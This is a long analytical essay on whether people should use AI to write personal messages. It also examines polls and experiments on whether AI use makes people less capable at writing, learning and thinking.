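The main argument for avoiding AI in personal messages is that people value the effort that goes into writing them. Claessens told the Associated Press that people want effort in their relationships because it signals that the other person is invested in them. In his team's studies, people who put in less effort by using AI seemed less authentic and seemed to care less about the task.

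The argument holds even if effort has no value in itself, because effort can be evidence that the writer cares. Suppose that half of a widow's acquaintances care about her and half only feel obliged to write. Before chatbots, 80% of those who cared sent a long, thoughtful letter, and so did 10% of the others. Such a letter had an 89% chance of coming from someone who cared (80 / (80 + 10)). If chatbots raise the 10% to 60%, the chance falls to 57% (80 / (80 + 60)). Once the widow knows this, she has less reason to be comforted by any such letter, so people who send AI-written letters also make the letters that others wrote themselves less comforting.

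However, someone can put effort into a condolence message without wording it themselves. A man who spends an evening telling a chatbot about his late friend and rejecting draft after draft has put in more effort than someone who copies two lines from a website. But his friend's widow can't see that work, and if he tells her about the chatbot, she may assume the message took ten seconds.

Another argument is that people find out what they think by writing it down. Suppose a woman starts a eulogy for her father, intending to praise his generosity. Every story she remembers is about his temper, and by the third page she is writing about how he learned to apologise. If she had asked an AI for a eulogy about a generous father, the result might have been beautifully written, but she would not have found out what she had to say about him.

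This applies much better to eulogies and essays than to cover letters, since most job applicants already know what they think. It is also an argument against asking AI for a finished text, not against using AI at all. The woman could have the chatbot ask her questions about her father and then write the eulogy herself. In *I’m Writing a Friend’s Eulogy. Can I Use AI?*, the etiquette columnist Lizzie Post starts her reply to a reader from the principle "Keep the person in personal," which is compatible with this approach.

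In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, participants often said that an AI's paragraph reflected their political opinion better than their own did, which is a difficulty for the argument. The AI's paragraph may have expressed what they had been trying to say, or they may have adopted a tidier opinion than the one they held. Neither they nor the researchers could easily tell which had happened.

### Secretaries, greeting cards and speechwriters

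One reply is that people have never written everything themselves. Executives had secretaries, politicians have speechwriters, and shops sell sympathy cards with printed messages. Claessens himself notes that people use ready-made birthday cards and put other people's poems in love notes. If people can express real affection with a printed verse, they can arguably do so with a generated one.

The comparison with greeting cards supports the use of AI text when the recipient knows about it, but gives little support to undisclosed use. The recipient of a printed card can see that the sender didn't write the verse. She takes the card as evidence that someone remembered her, chose it and paid for the stamp. Voters also know that presidents have speechwriters. But when someone sends a chatbot's letter in their own name, the recipient will usually credit them with the words.

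People can disapprove of a practice even if it is old. Ghostwriting, for example, has been common in medical research, but concern about it helped bring about formal rules on who may be called an author.

Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests that people not use AI to write their wedding vows if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner about it. This is a sensible test for deception, but people can be uncomfortable for bad reasons. A man with dyslexia might hate to admit that a chatbot organized his letter, even though he decided all of its content.

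The strongest reply is based on writers like him. Tai and Claessens both think AI can be justified for people with learning disabilities, and for couples who don't share a native language. In these cases, the argument from effort supports using AI. Someone who finds writing hard may spend an hour on three muddled lines that look careless, and AI can make their care visible. A general rule against AI in personal letters would barely affect fluent writers but would make writing much harder for these people. Exempting them would solve only part of the problem, because they would have to explain their difficulties to every recipient.

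Still, a friend who knows the writer has dyslexia may treasure the three muddled lines. Newman thinks imperfection helps make personal messages endearing. This is more plausible for a birthday card than for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, where the writer mainly needs to be understood.

### Settled preference or passing norm?

People may keep avoiding AI for important texts because they value writing them, or they may start using it once everyone else does. Boles (2026), in *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, describes a culture still struggling to set boundaries, and Newman expects norms to emerge about when AI is appropriate. Polls so far don't show a simple drift towards acceptance. The share of people who would not consider using AI for email rose from 44% in YouGov's *AI Uses*, an earlier poll with the same question, to 52% in April 2026. The share who had used it was 20%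 both times. For drafting or proofreading, the share who would not consider it rose from 33% to 39%.

Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who never write with AI fell. Both trends are possible if undecided people are deciding either to use AI or to refuse it. The share who hadn't used AI for an email but would consider it dropped from 29% to 23%. People who try AI for work may also become more protective of their private letters, but polls that survey different people each time can't show whether individuals changed.

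Resistance to AI-written work may not fade with younger generations. Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but in Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of those under 30 said they would like a song less if they learned AI had written it, compared with 26% of those 65 and over.

The best evidence would come from asking the same people every year about the same texts, specifying how much AI help each involves. If people's reasons for avoiding AI are as different as they seem, avoidance should change differently depending on the text. It should fall for cover letters and official correspondence, because people will worry less about errors as they see fewer of them. Objections about sincerity should persist longer, because a more accurate model doesn't make a condolence letter more heartfelt.

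Researchers could also test directly whether people are following a norm. They could tell a random half of participants how many others had used AI for a thank-you letter, then ask all participants how willing they would be to do so themselves. The figure should affect the answers of people who avoid AI because they think using it goes against the norm, but not those of people who want to write their own letters.

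A stricter test would ask participants to write a real letter to a friend and let them choose whether to use AI. The researchers would promise some participants that the friend would never find out whether they had used it, and tell the others that the friend would. If avoidance largely disappeared among those promised secrecy, fear of the friend's reaction would explain most of it. Some people would probably still write alone, and a follow-up a few years later could show whether they had changed their minds.

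## The fear that AI makes people less capable

Some people write their own letters and essays to stay in practice, because they think a skill they hand over to a chatbot will fade. Many more believe that AI is making people in general less capable. In American polls this belief is usually much more common than its opposite, and it is most common among young adults, who are also the most likely to use chatbots. But few people who use AI say that their own abilities have suffered.

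### Six fears in one

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it in one's head. A shopping list, for example, saves people from having to remember what to buy, and they regard this as harmless. People who worry about AI think it takes over more important tasks, but the kinds of harm they fear may be quite different from one another.

Suppose Priya, a trainee at an insurance company, has a chatbot write all her weekly reports. She may just be getting lazy, in which case she could still write a report if she had to. She may also be learning less, because she never practises a skill she doesn't yet have. Her manager wrote such reports himself for twenty years, so he has a skill to lose, and after a year of using the chatbot he may be slow and clumsy without it. Both may stop asking whether a report's conclusions follow from its figures, which would be a decline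 in critical thinking, and both may have fewer ideas of their own. The broadest fear is that they are becoming less intelligent, which would affect even tasks unrelated to reports.

Evidence for one of these fears is poor evidence for the others. If the chatbot stops working on the day a report is due, the manager will probably overcome their laziness within hours, but Priya can't learn to write a report in a morning. The Czech statement that people are "becoming dumber" could cover almost any of these fears, so agreement with it is weak evidence of which one a person holds.

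### Lazier, but not always less smart

Gallup's October 2025 survey for Lira and colleagues separates these fears better than most surveys do. Of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it reduces their ability to learn. At least 16% (79 − 63) therefore agreed that AI makes people lazier but did not agree that it makes them less smart.

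Respondents chose from six answers ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option, so these percentages include people who agreed only slightly. The average answer was 4.37 for "lazier" and 3.93 for "less smart", on a scale with a midpoint of 3.5. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards believing that AI makes people less smart.

Respondents also rated the statement that AI makes people "more smart". The average was 2.80, further below the midpoint than the "less smart" average was above it. If respondents had been agreeing out of habit, both averages would have been above the midpoint. The two statements aren't exact opposites, though, because someone who thinks AI has no effect on intelligence would reject both.

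Fear about intelligence extends beyond the young. Lira and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which 62% of American adults predicted that generative AI would lead to "humans becoming less intelligent". They also cite a 2024 survey of schoolteachers and other educators, in which 24% said AI does more harm than good and 6% said it does more good than harm. Educators see a lot of other people's work, but they may notice a bad essay written by a chatbot more readily than a good one by a pupil who used a chatbot to prepare.

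### Creativity, problem-solving and deep thinking

More Americans expect AI to harm creative thinking than problem-solving. In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better. For problem-solving, 38% expected people to get worse and 29% expected them to get better. Respondents may have felt that a problem is solved no matter who finds the answer, but that an idea from a chatbot is not one's own. Pew didn't specify whether people would have AI available when they solved these problems, which could easily affect the answers.

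People raise this fear even when pollsters don't suggest it. Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) covers a wider range of abilities. In July 2025, the Elon University centre asked 1,005 adults from a probability panel how AI would affect twelve human capacities and behaviours by 2035. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones for all twelve. The table shows the six most relevant to thinking and learning, plus social and emotional intelligence, which had the worst result. Respondents who gave neither a positive nor a negative answer expected equal amounts of good and bad change, expected little change or didn't know.

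| Capacity | More negative change | More positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% |
| Capacity and willingness to think deeply | 53% | 14% |
| Thinking analytically about thinking | 53% | 10% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 17% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% |

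The item about deep thinking mixes ability with effort. Respondents would probably choose "more negative" whether they expected people to lose the ability to think deeply or to keep it but stop using it. The item about learning similarly mixes curiosity with learning, though people can be curious without learning anything.

The poll's introduction may also have pushed answers towards dramatic change, because it told respondents to imagine how AI might affect "our human operating system, our essence". When asked a general question before they saw the list, only 25% said language models would change what it means to be human mostly for the worse, whereas an average of 47% gave a negative answer for each item on the list. These results don't necessarily conflict, because another 41% had expected good and bad changes to be about equal. Someone could expect people to think less deeply but live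 longer, and would be unable to record the benefit on a list of mental capacities.

According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), more educated respondents were more likely to expect AI to harm people's mental abilities, although educated people are usually more optimistic about new technology. They may value these abilities more, or depend on them more for income and self-respect. The centre had asked experts the same questions six months earlier. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about creativity, curiosity, decision-making and analytical thinking, but about equally worried about deep thinking. The experts were not a random sample of any profession, so the comparison is rough.

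### Little of this is about writing

None of these surveys asked whether AI will make people worse at writing. Lira and colleagues' statements are about "AI" in general, and someone who agreed with them could have been thinking of homework, coding or a friend who uses ChatGPT for meal ideas. Writing is among young adults' most common uses of AI, after searching for information, so many respondents were probably thinking of it, but the survey doesn't show how many.

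Lira and colleagues showed 150 people the design of an experiment in which participants practised writing cover letters, and asked them to predict who would learn more. About 65% thought people practising alone would learn more than people practising with an AI tool, but the experiment found the opposite. One forecaster said that AI "essentially just gives them the answer". People who had used AI more were not significantly more optimistic about learning with it. The general fear therefore seems to extend to writing, at least when people think about practising a particular skill.

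The surveys described here are also all American. People in India are about four times as likely as people in Britain to be comfortable with AI-made news, and the two countries' views of AI's effect on the mind may differ as much. The Czech study didn't report how many participants agreed with its statement, so we can't use it to compare Czech views with American ones.

### Other people's minds and one's own

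Americans worry much more about AI's effect on other people's abilities than on their own. In Elon's May 2026 poll, Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. But among language model users, far more said that AI had improved their own abilities than said it had worsened them.

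| Users' own ability or trait | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% |

This difference between the harm people expect AI to do to others and the harm they report for themselves is called the self-other gap. Gottfried and colleagues found something similar in Pew's February 2026 survey, where 21% of adults, or about 43% of chatbot users, thought chatbots helped their own creativity, roughly twice the share who thought chatbots hurt it. Users were less worried about their productivity, which about 61% said chatbots helped and 10% said they hurt.

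At least some of the time, 51% of the language model users in Elon's survey felt that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% felt that they were cheating. The same share, 39%, said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Only 8% said that AI had worsened their critical thinking, so at least 31% of users felt too dependent without reporting that harm (39 − 8).

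People can feel lazy without feeling less able. Over-dependence on AI is harder to reconcile with undamaged critical thinking, because critical thinking largely means thinking for oneself. These users may have meant that the damage hadn't happened yet.

### Are people flattering themselves?

People tend to think well of themselves, and many believe that advertising and propaganda influence everyone else more than them. They could easily believe the same about AI. A user who says that chatbots are ruining other people's minds but sharpening his own may be overrating himself, as people often do when they judge their own driving.

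But people who only wanted to look good would probably not have told a pollster that they felt lazy or like cheats. In Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who practised writing with AI didn't overstate what they had learned either. They reported learning about as much as people who had practised alone, when they had learned more. However, they practised only cover letters, in one short session, and people may judge themselves less carefully after two years of daily use.

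Another possibility is that people can't see the damage to their own skills. A manager who has had a chatbot rewrite his emails since 2023 can truthfully say that AI has improved his written communication, because the emails are better. He may have become a worse writer, but he has no recent unaided emails to compare. The 49% who reported an improvement in writing probably include both people who have learned from the chatbot and people who only send better text.

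### Are the users right?

The reports could also be accurate. Two-thirds of users in Elon's survey said they checked AI's answers against other sources, and 46% said they compared the answers of several models. People who do this regularly may well get better at evaluating information. Users have had more opportunity than non-users to see what AI does to their work, and those who felt it was harming them may have stopped using it.

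However, people probably check less often than they say they do. 73% of Elon's users said they followed AI's recommendations at least sometimes, which is risky unless they check first.

If the users' reports are right, the public's fear for other people must be at least partly wrong. Most of the "fellow humans" whom respondents worried about are either users like those in the poll, who mostly report no harm, or people who don't use AI and can't lose much by it. The fear could then be correct only about the future or about people the poll missed, such as children. Adults' reports about themselves don't contradict parents and teachers who worry about twelve-year-olds using chatbots.

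### Or are the questions too different?

Much of the gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. Elon asked everyone about other people but only AI users about themselves, and users have a better opinion of AI. It also asked about the future of other people's critical thinking, but about changes so far in the respondents' own. And someone who isn't confident that people will keep an ability doesn't necessarily think they will lose it.

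Many frequent AI users expect it to make people in general more capable. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports that 46% of Americans who used AI daily expected it to make people better at solving problems, and 39% expected it to make people better at making decisions. In a 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*), 44% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on education and skill development over the next ten years, and 31% expected a negative one. Among all adults, 29% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one.

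So part of the gap is a difference of opinion between users and non-users rather than a double standard. A gap remains, though, because 31% of heavy users is far more than the 8% of Elon's users who thought AI had harmed their own critical thinking. The two questions also cover different subjects and times, so the 23-point difference isn't a measure of vanity.

Pew's February 2026 survey comes closest to a fair comparison because it asked the same people the same question about society and about themselves. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society, and 31% expected it to have a negative impact on them personally. For a positive impact, the figures were 16% for society and 23% for themselves. The self-other gap is therefore real but much smaller than Elon's figures suggest. Even this smaller gap may be partly rational. A retired person can expect AI to destroy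 jobs without expecting to lose one, and people who never use chatbots have some reason to think AI won't weaken their own minds.

Answers can depend more on the time frame than on the subject. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said that AI's overall influence on their life so far had been positive, and about 4% said negative. Pew's 23% were predicting the next 20 years, and people can enjoy using AI today while being uneasy about how it will affect them later.

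This evidence suggests that much of the gap between how people judge AI's effect on others and on themselves comes from surveys asking different questions about each. People may also be flattering themselves, failing to notice their own decline, or judging themselves correctly. Pollsters could ask users whether AI has so far made most users better or worse at writing without help, then ask the same question about the respondent. The answers would show whether people hold a double standard, but researchers would have to test respondents' unaided writing to find out whether they are right about themselves.

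### Young people who expect harm to themselves

Young Americans seem less inclined to exempt themselves from the risk. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, asked how AI would help or hurt aspects of "your lives". Of the respondents, 42% expected AI to hurt them in thinking carefully about information, and 38% in coming up with new ideas. In both cases, fewer expected it to help. Their answers aren't directly comparable with those of Elon's users, because they were predicting the future and 19% of them never used AI.

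From the same survey, Gallup reports that 80% thought AI tools were likely to make it harder for them to learn in the future, including 34% who thought it very likely. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the question was about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" and didn't mention the respondent's own learning. A student who uses a chatbot as a tutor could agree that a tool for finishing homework faster would be bad for learning without worrying about her own.

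### Why the young are more worried

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows the same age pattern when people judge their own creativity. The table's two middle columns are approximate because they convert Pew's percentages of all adults into percentages of chatbot users. The last column is from Annenberg's summer 2026 survey.

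| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Users: helps own creativity | Users: hurts own creativity | Expect harm to education and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 38% | 30% | 51% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 44% | 23% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 48% | 17% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 43% | 9% | 29% |

Heavy use of AI doesn't seem to explain why young adults worry about it. People in their thirties and forties are at least as likely to use chatbots daily, but they worry less. In Annenberg's survey, 31% of heavy users expected AI to harm education and skills, compared with 49% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. This doesn't prove that using AI reassures people, because those who fear it may avoid it.

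The surveys give little support to one possible explanation, that young people have more to lose. A fifty-year-old learned to write long before ChatGPT and can fall back on that, whereas a student who has always had a chatbot doesn't know what she could have learned without one. If this were the main reason, people still at school should be the most worried. But Gallup found that a much smaller share of the younger members of its sample than of the older ones thought AI was very likely to make learning harder. Lira and colleagues found no relationship between age and these fears among people aged 18 to 28. However, school pupils may just not have noticed what they are missing.

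Young adults may also see more of the effects on others. After its survey, the Project Liberty Institute interviewed some respondents aged 18 to 29. Several mentioned impatience with tasks and with other people, unwillingness to learn by trial and error, and caring more about the result than about how one gets there. The institute concludes that their views come from careful thought, not from fear of losing jobs or ignorance of how AI works. But people who agree to a long interview about AI have probably thought about it more than most, so this may not be true of young adults in general.

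Young adults' broader pessimism about AI probably explains more. In 2026, Annenberg asked about AI's impact in 13 areas, from medical research to household utility costs, and in every area adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to expect harm. The average gap was about 17 percentage points. For education and skills it was 22, the third largest, after the environment and utility costs. Young adults are therefore somewhat more worried about skills than their general pessimism would predict, but that pessimism would still account for most of the gap.

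Worry about jobs may be part of that pessimism. In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Young people who expect AI to take the jobs they are training for may easily believe that it is also making them worse at those jobs.

The difference between age groups is almost the same if we leave out the people who answered "not sure". Older people gave that answer more often, which could make them look less worried than they are. Among the remaining people, about 54% of those under 30 expect harm to education and skills, compared with 33% of those 65 and over.

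Many young adults who think AI is harmful may go on using it because they feel they have little choice. In Gallup's survey, 52% of school pupils thought they would need to know how to use AI for further study, and 48% for their careers. A student may believe that chatbots are making her whole class worse at writing, but if she alone stops using them, her classmates will write no better and her grades may suffer.

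### Is the fear growing?

Americans have become more uneasy about AI in general. Pew found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 31% to 55%, close to the 59% among people aged 65 and over.

It is less clear that more people now fear for human abilities in particular. Gallup found no significant change between 2025 and 2026 in young people's concern about critical thinking, but fewer of them believed in AI's benefits. The share who agreed that AI could help them learn faster fell seven points to 46%, and the share who agreed that it could help them finish work faster fell ten points to 56%. Excitement about AI fell 14 points to 22%. Young people used AI about as often as before, and daily users also became less excited, so the change can't be attributed to people who had never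 tried it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 survey, found that more Americans than before thought AI did more harm than good in education. That could reflect growing fear of lost skills, but also anger about cheating or about teachers who use chatbots to mark essays. The 2024 poll on "humans becoming less intelligent" found 62% and the 2025 survey by Lira and colleagues found 63%, but one covered all adults and the other only young ones. None of these pollsters has asked the whole public the same question about lost abilities over several years.

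### Writing, calculators and search engines

Earlier technologies also raised fears that people would become less capable. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. When cheap pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s, parents and teachers worried that children would never learn arithmetic. Search engines raised similar worries about memory.

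The earlier fears were partly right, although some people dismiss the current one because civilisation survived each invention. Lira and colleagues cite research finding that people were less likely to memorise information if they knew they could easily find it online, and that drivers who relied on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory. Many people could recite a long poem when books were scarce, but few can now. Most people would say that gaining books was worth losing this ability, because a library is more useful than a good memory.

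The comparison also depends on how someone uses AI. A calculator does the sum, but the user decides which sum to do. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in a letter of complaint is similar, and its user risks little more than becoming worse at spelling. If the user types only "complain to my landlord about the damp", the chatbot also chooses the arguments, their order and the tone. Lira and colleagues mention this as a reason AI might be more harmful than earlier tools, since it can replace thinking as well as the storage or retrieval of facts.

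## What experiments say about the fear

The fear that heavy use of AI makes people less capable usually rests on three claims: AI spares people effort, people who make less effort learn less, and skills fade when people stop using them. Each claim is plausible but may be false. A chatbot can give people more to read and think about. A good teacher can save pupils effort and still help them learn. Someone who has AI write her emails may write enough other things to stay in practice.

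The fear of cognitive decline is about what people can do without AI, which many studies don't measure. Some measure the quality of text people write with a chatbot, and others ask people whether they think less than they used to. The best evidence comes from testing people without AI after they have used it, preferably long enough afterwards to show whether any effect lasts.

### Practising cover letters

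Lira and colleagues gave 2,238 online participants a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. They then randomly assigned each person to rewrite a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied these principles, rewrite it alone, or skip the practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a different letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled. About 87% came back for a similar test the next day.

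GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles. The table shows the averages, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Group | Practice letter | Test without AI | Test without AI, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 6.05 | 5.01 | 5.34 |
| Practised alone | 4.58 | 4.53 | 4.79 |
| Did not practise | – | 4.41 | 4.73 |

People wrote letters that scored about 1.5 points higher while they had the AI tool. Without it, they still scored about half a point higher than people who had practised alone. This second gap was 0.38 standard deviations (d = 0.38), which means that the average person who practised with AI did better than about 65% of those who practised alone. A day later, d was 0.41. Most people who predicted the result had expected the opposite.

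People who used AI made less effort. They rated their effort at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for people practising alone, and spent 3.7 minutes on the letter instead of 4.2. They also typed less, by between about 11% and about three-quarters, depending on which of the paper's calculations is used. But 95% of them changed something in the AI's version before submitting it.

Average writing time rose with greater access to a language model in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a small experiment with eight people per group. Most participants started writing by themselves and turned to the model later, mainly for ideas and arguments.

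The cover-letter result counts against the idea that less effort always means less learning. However, people who practised alone scored only slightly higher than people who hadn't practised, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so there was little learning for AI to reduce. Even the people who practised alone had some input from AI, because everyone who practised saw one improvement suggested by GPT-4o.

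People mostly learned layout from the AI. About 72% of the half-point advantage came from two of the five principles, formatting and ease of navigation. The gain for short words and simple sentences was only 0.18 points. Other participants slightly preferred the AI group's letters. When choosing between pairs of letters as if they were hiring, they picked the AI group's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for those who hadn't practised.

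### Editors and examples

In another experiment, Lira and colleagues had 2,997 people rewrite a letter alone, then improve it the next day using the AI tool, Google Search, or a professional editor's revision and comments. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. Participants then took a test without any help. Those who had used AI scored higher than those who had used Google (d = 0.46) and slightly higher than those who had worked with an editor (d = 0.20).

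A separate group of 150 people, who were asked to imagine taking part, expected the editors to be more helpful than the AI. They were willing to pay 38 cents for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the AI's.

The claim that AI taught better than the editors depends on the scoring. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same principles the tool applied. That scale rewards brevity and clear layout, so an editor who strengthened an applicant's argument would gain little. Human judges showed almost no preference between the two groups, choosing letters from one of them 51% of the time. It is still impressive that a few minutes with a program helped people's letters as much as personal feedback from an experienced editor.

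Lira and colleagues then tested whether people needed to work with the AI at all. Some of the 2,003 participants only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit and wasn't labelled as AI-written. They typed nothing and spent about three minutes less than people practising alone. In the test they did better than people who had practised alone (d = 0.37) and about as well as those who had practised with the tool. The advantage over practising alone lasted to the next day (d = 0.32).

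A good example therefore seems to have been enough. Teachers have long handed out model letters, and one written by a person might have worked just as well. The AI's advantage is that it can produce an example in seconds from the learner's own letter. In the first experiment, however, people who saw a better AI version didn't then write noticeably better letters themselves, which fits this explanation less well. Perhaps the AI's versions were too similar in quality for the differences to matter.

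These experiments covered one kind of text, with a single short practice session and a test no more than a day later. Participants rewrote existing letters, so they never had to decide what to say. Someone who learns from an AI example to put her main achievement in bold may still not know which achievement to mention. Lira and colleagues present the results as proof that AI can help people learn to write, but leave open whether repeated use would keep helping.

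### Brain recordings and forgotten sentences

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for the opposite view. Its 54 participants wrote essays in three groups of 18, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity. Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the scalp were related, was weakest in people who used ChatGPT and strongest in people who used no tools. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them minutes later.

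For a fourth session, 18 participants returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and some of their connectivity measures were still low. The researchers call the possible long-term harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt". This session comes closest to testing whether AI use leaves people less capable, but it involved only a third of the participants, and they wrote on topics they had seen before.

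Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also criticised the analysis of the brain recordings, because the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests and did not clearly explain how they had corrected for so many. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is also inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

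Weaker connectivity may not mean less thinking. It could also reflect a different strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation, as Stanković and colleagues point out. Even if ChatGPT users did think less while writing, this would support only the claim that AI spares effort, not that it makes people worse at thinking.

The quoting result is also weak evidence of lost ability. People will find it harder to quote sentences they didn't compose, and someone can forget the wording of an essay and still understand its argument. The researchers asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers. People who used a search engine quoted about as well as people without tools, so getting help with an essay doesn't always make it harder to remember.

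Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted their results more cautiously than many people who discussed them. On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the conclusions preliminary and say that these may not apply to other tasks. The study is a reason to investigate whether AI weakens writing skills, but it is too small and indirect to show that AI does.

### When AI gives the answer

The evidence of harm is stronger in mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) concluded that the important difference was whether a chatbot would simply give answers. They ran the experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with textbooks and notes, others with GPT-4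 as an ordinary chatbot, and others with a GPT-4 tutor designed to help without giving the solution.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. The researchers think these pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor largely prevented this harm, and pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as the textbook group.

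People did better with AI in both the maths and the cover-letter experiments, but the effects afterwards were opposite. One likely reason is that a finished letter shows a learner most of what makes it good, whereas the answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve it. Writing can resemble either task. A reader can copy the layout of a good report, but can't see which figures its author checked or which arguments she rejected. People may therefore learn from having a chatbot improve their layout, but not from having it choose their arguments.

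Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found harm after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction problems, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three. In the larger of two fraction experiments, people who lost the AI solved 71% of those last problems, while people who worked alone throughout solved 77%. In a smaller reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%, and people who lost the AI also skipped more questions.

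How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the larger fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had performed similarly before the AI became available. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start.

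Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so these experiments don't show skills fading. People who had AI missed some practice. They may also have been less willing to work out the remaining problems by hand after losing its help, especially since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

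An experiment by Melumad and Yun used a task closer to writing. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants learned about a topic from either a Google search or an AI, then gave advice to a friend without help. People who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter and less helpful advice. Searchers had to open pages and combine what they found, which the AI did for its users. A chatbot's summary may save a writer time but leave her with less to say.

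### Skills people already have

These experiments are mainly about learning. On whether existing skills fade, Cash and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before an AI detection tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. After they had started using it for some examinations, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

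The drop took only months and affected trained professionals, so it is some of the most worrying evidence for the popular argument. But the researchers compared records from before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes could have contributed. The doctors also hadn't stopped examining patients. They may have become less watchful because they were used to an alert, without forgetting what an adenoma looks like. An editor who relies on a spellchecker might similarly miss errors on a printed page, then recover after a week of careful reading.

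Cash and colleagues think AI is less likely to damage basic mental abilities, such as working memory and attention. Practising one mental task generally improves performance on that task but not thinking overall, so handing a task to AI may likewise affect only that task. This argument isn't conclusive, because people may still easily lose abilities that are hard to improve. Schooling also appears to raise basic abilities modestly, so children who hand over much of their schoolwork could be at greater risk. Still, a decline in someone's letter-writing is little reason to think they are becoming less intelligent.

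Most evidence about people who write for a living is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported less mental effort when they used AI. Liu and colleagues point out that such evidence is correlational. An analyst who reports less effort may have stopped checking figures or may only have stopped retyping them, and neither would show whether she could still evaluate a report by herself.

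*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers on whether they saw AI as a rival, a collaborator or both. Writers who saw it more as a rival reported putting more effort into maintaining their skills. Those who saw it more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction.

The paper also says that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but its results don't show this. The researchers didn't test anyone's skills. They asked participants once how much effort they put into developing their skills compared with before they used AI, so the study couldn't detect any deterioration. Collaboration had no relationship with effort on writing skills (a coefficient of 0.000) and a slightly positive one with effort on cognitive skills.

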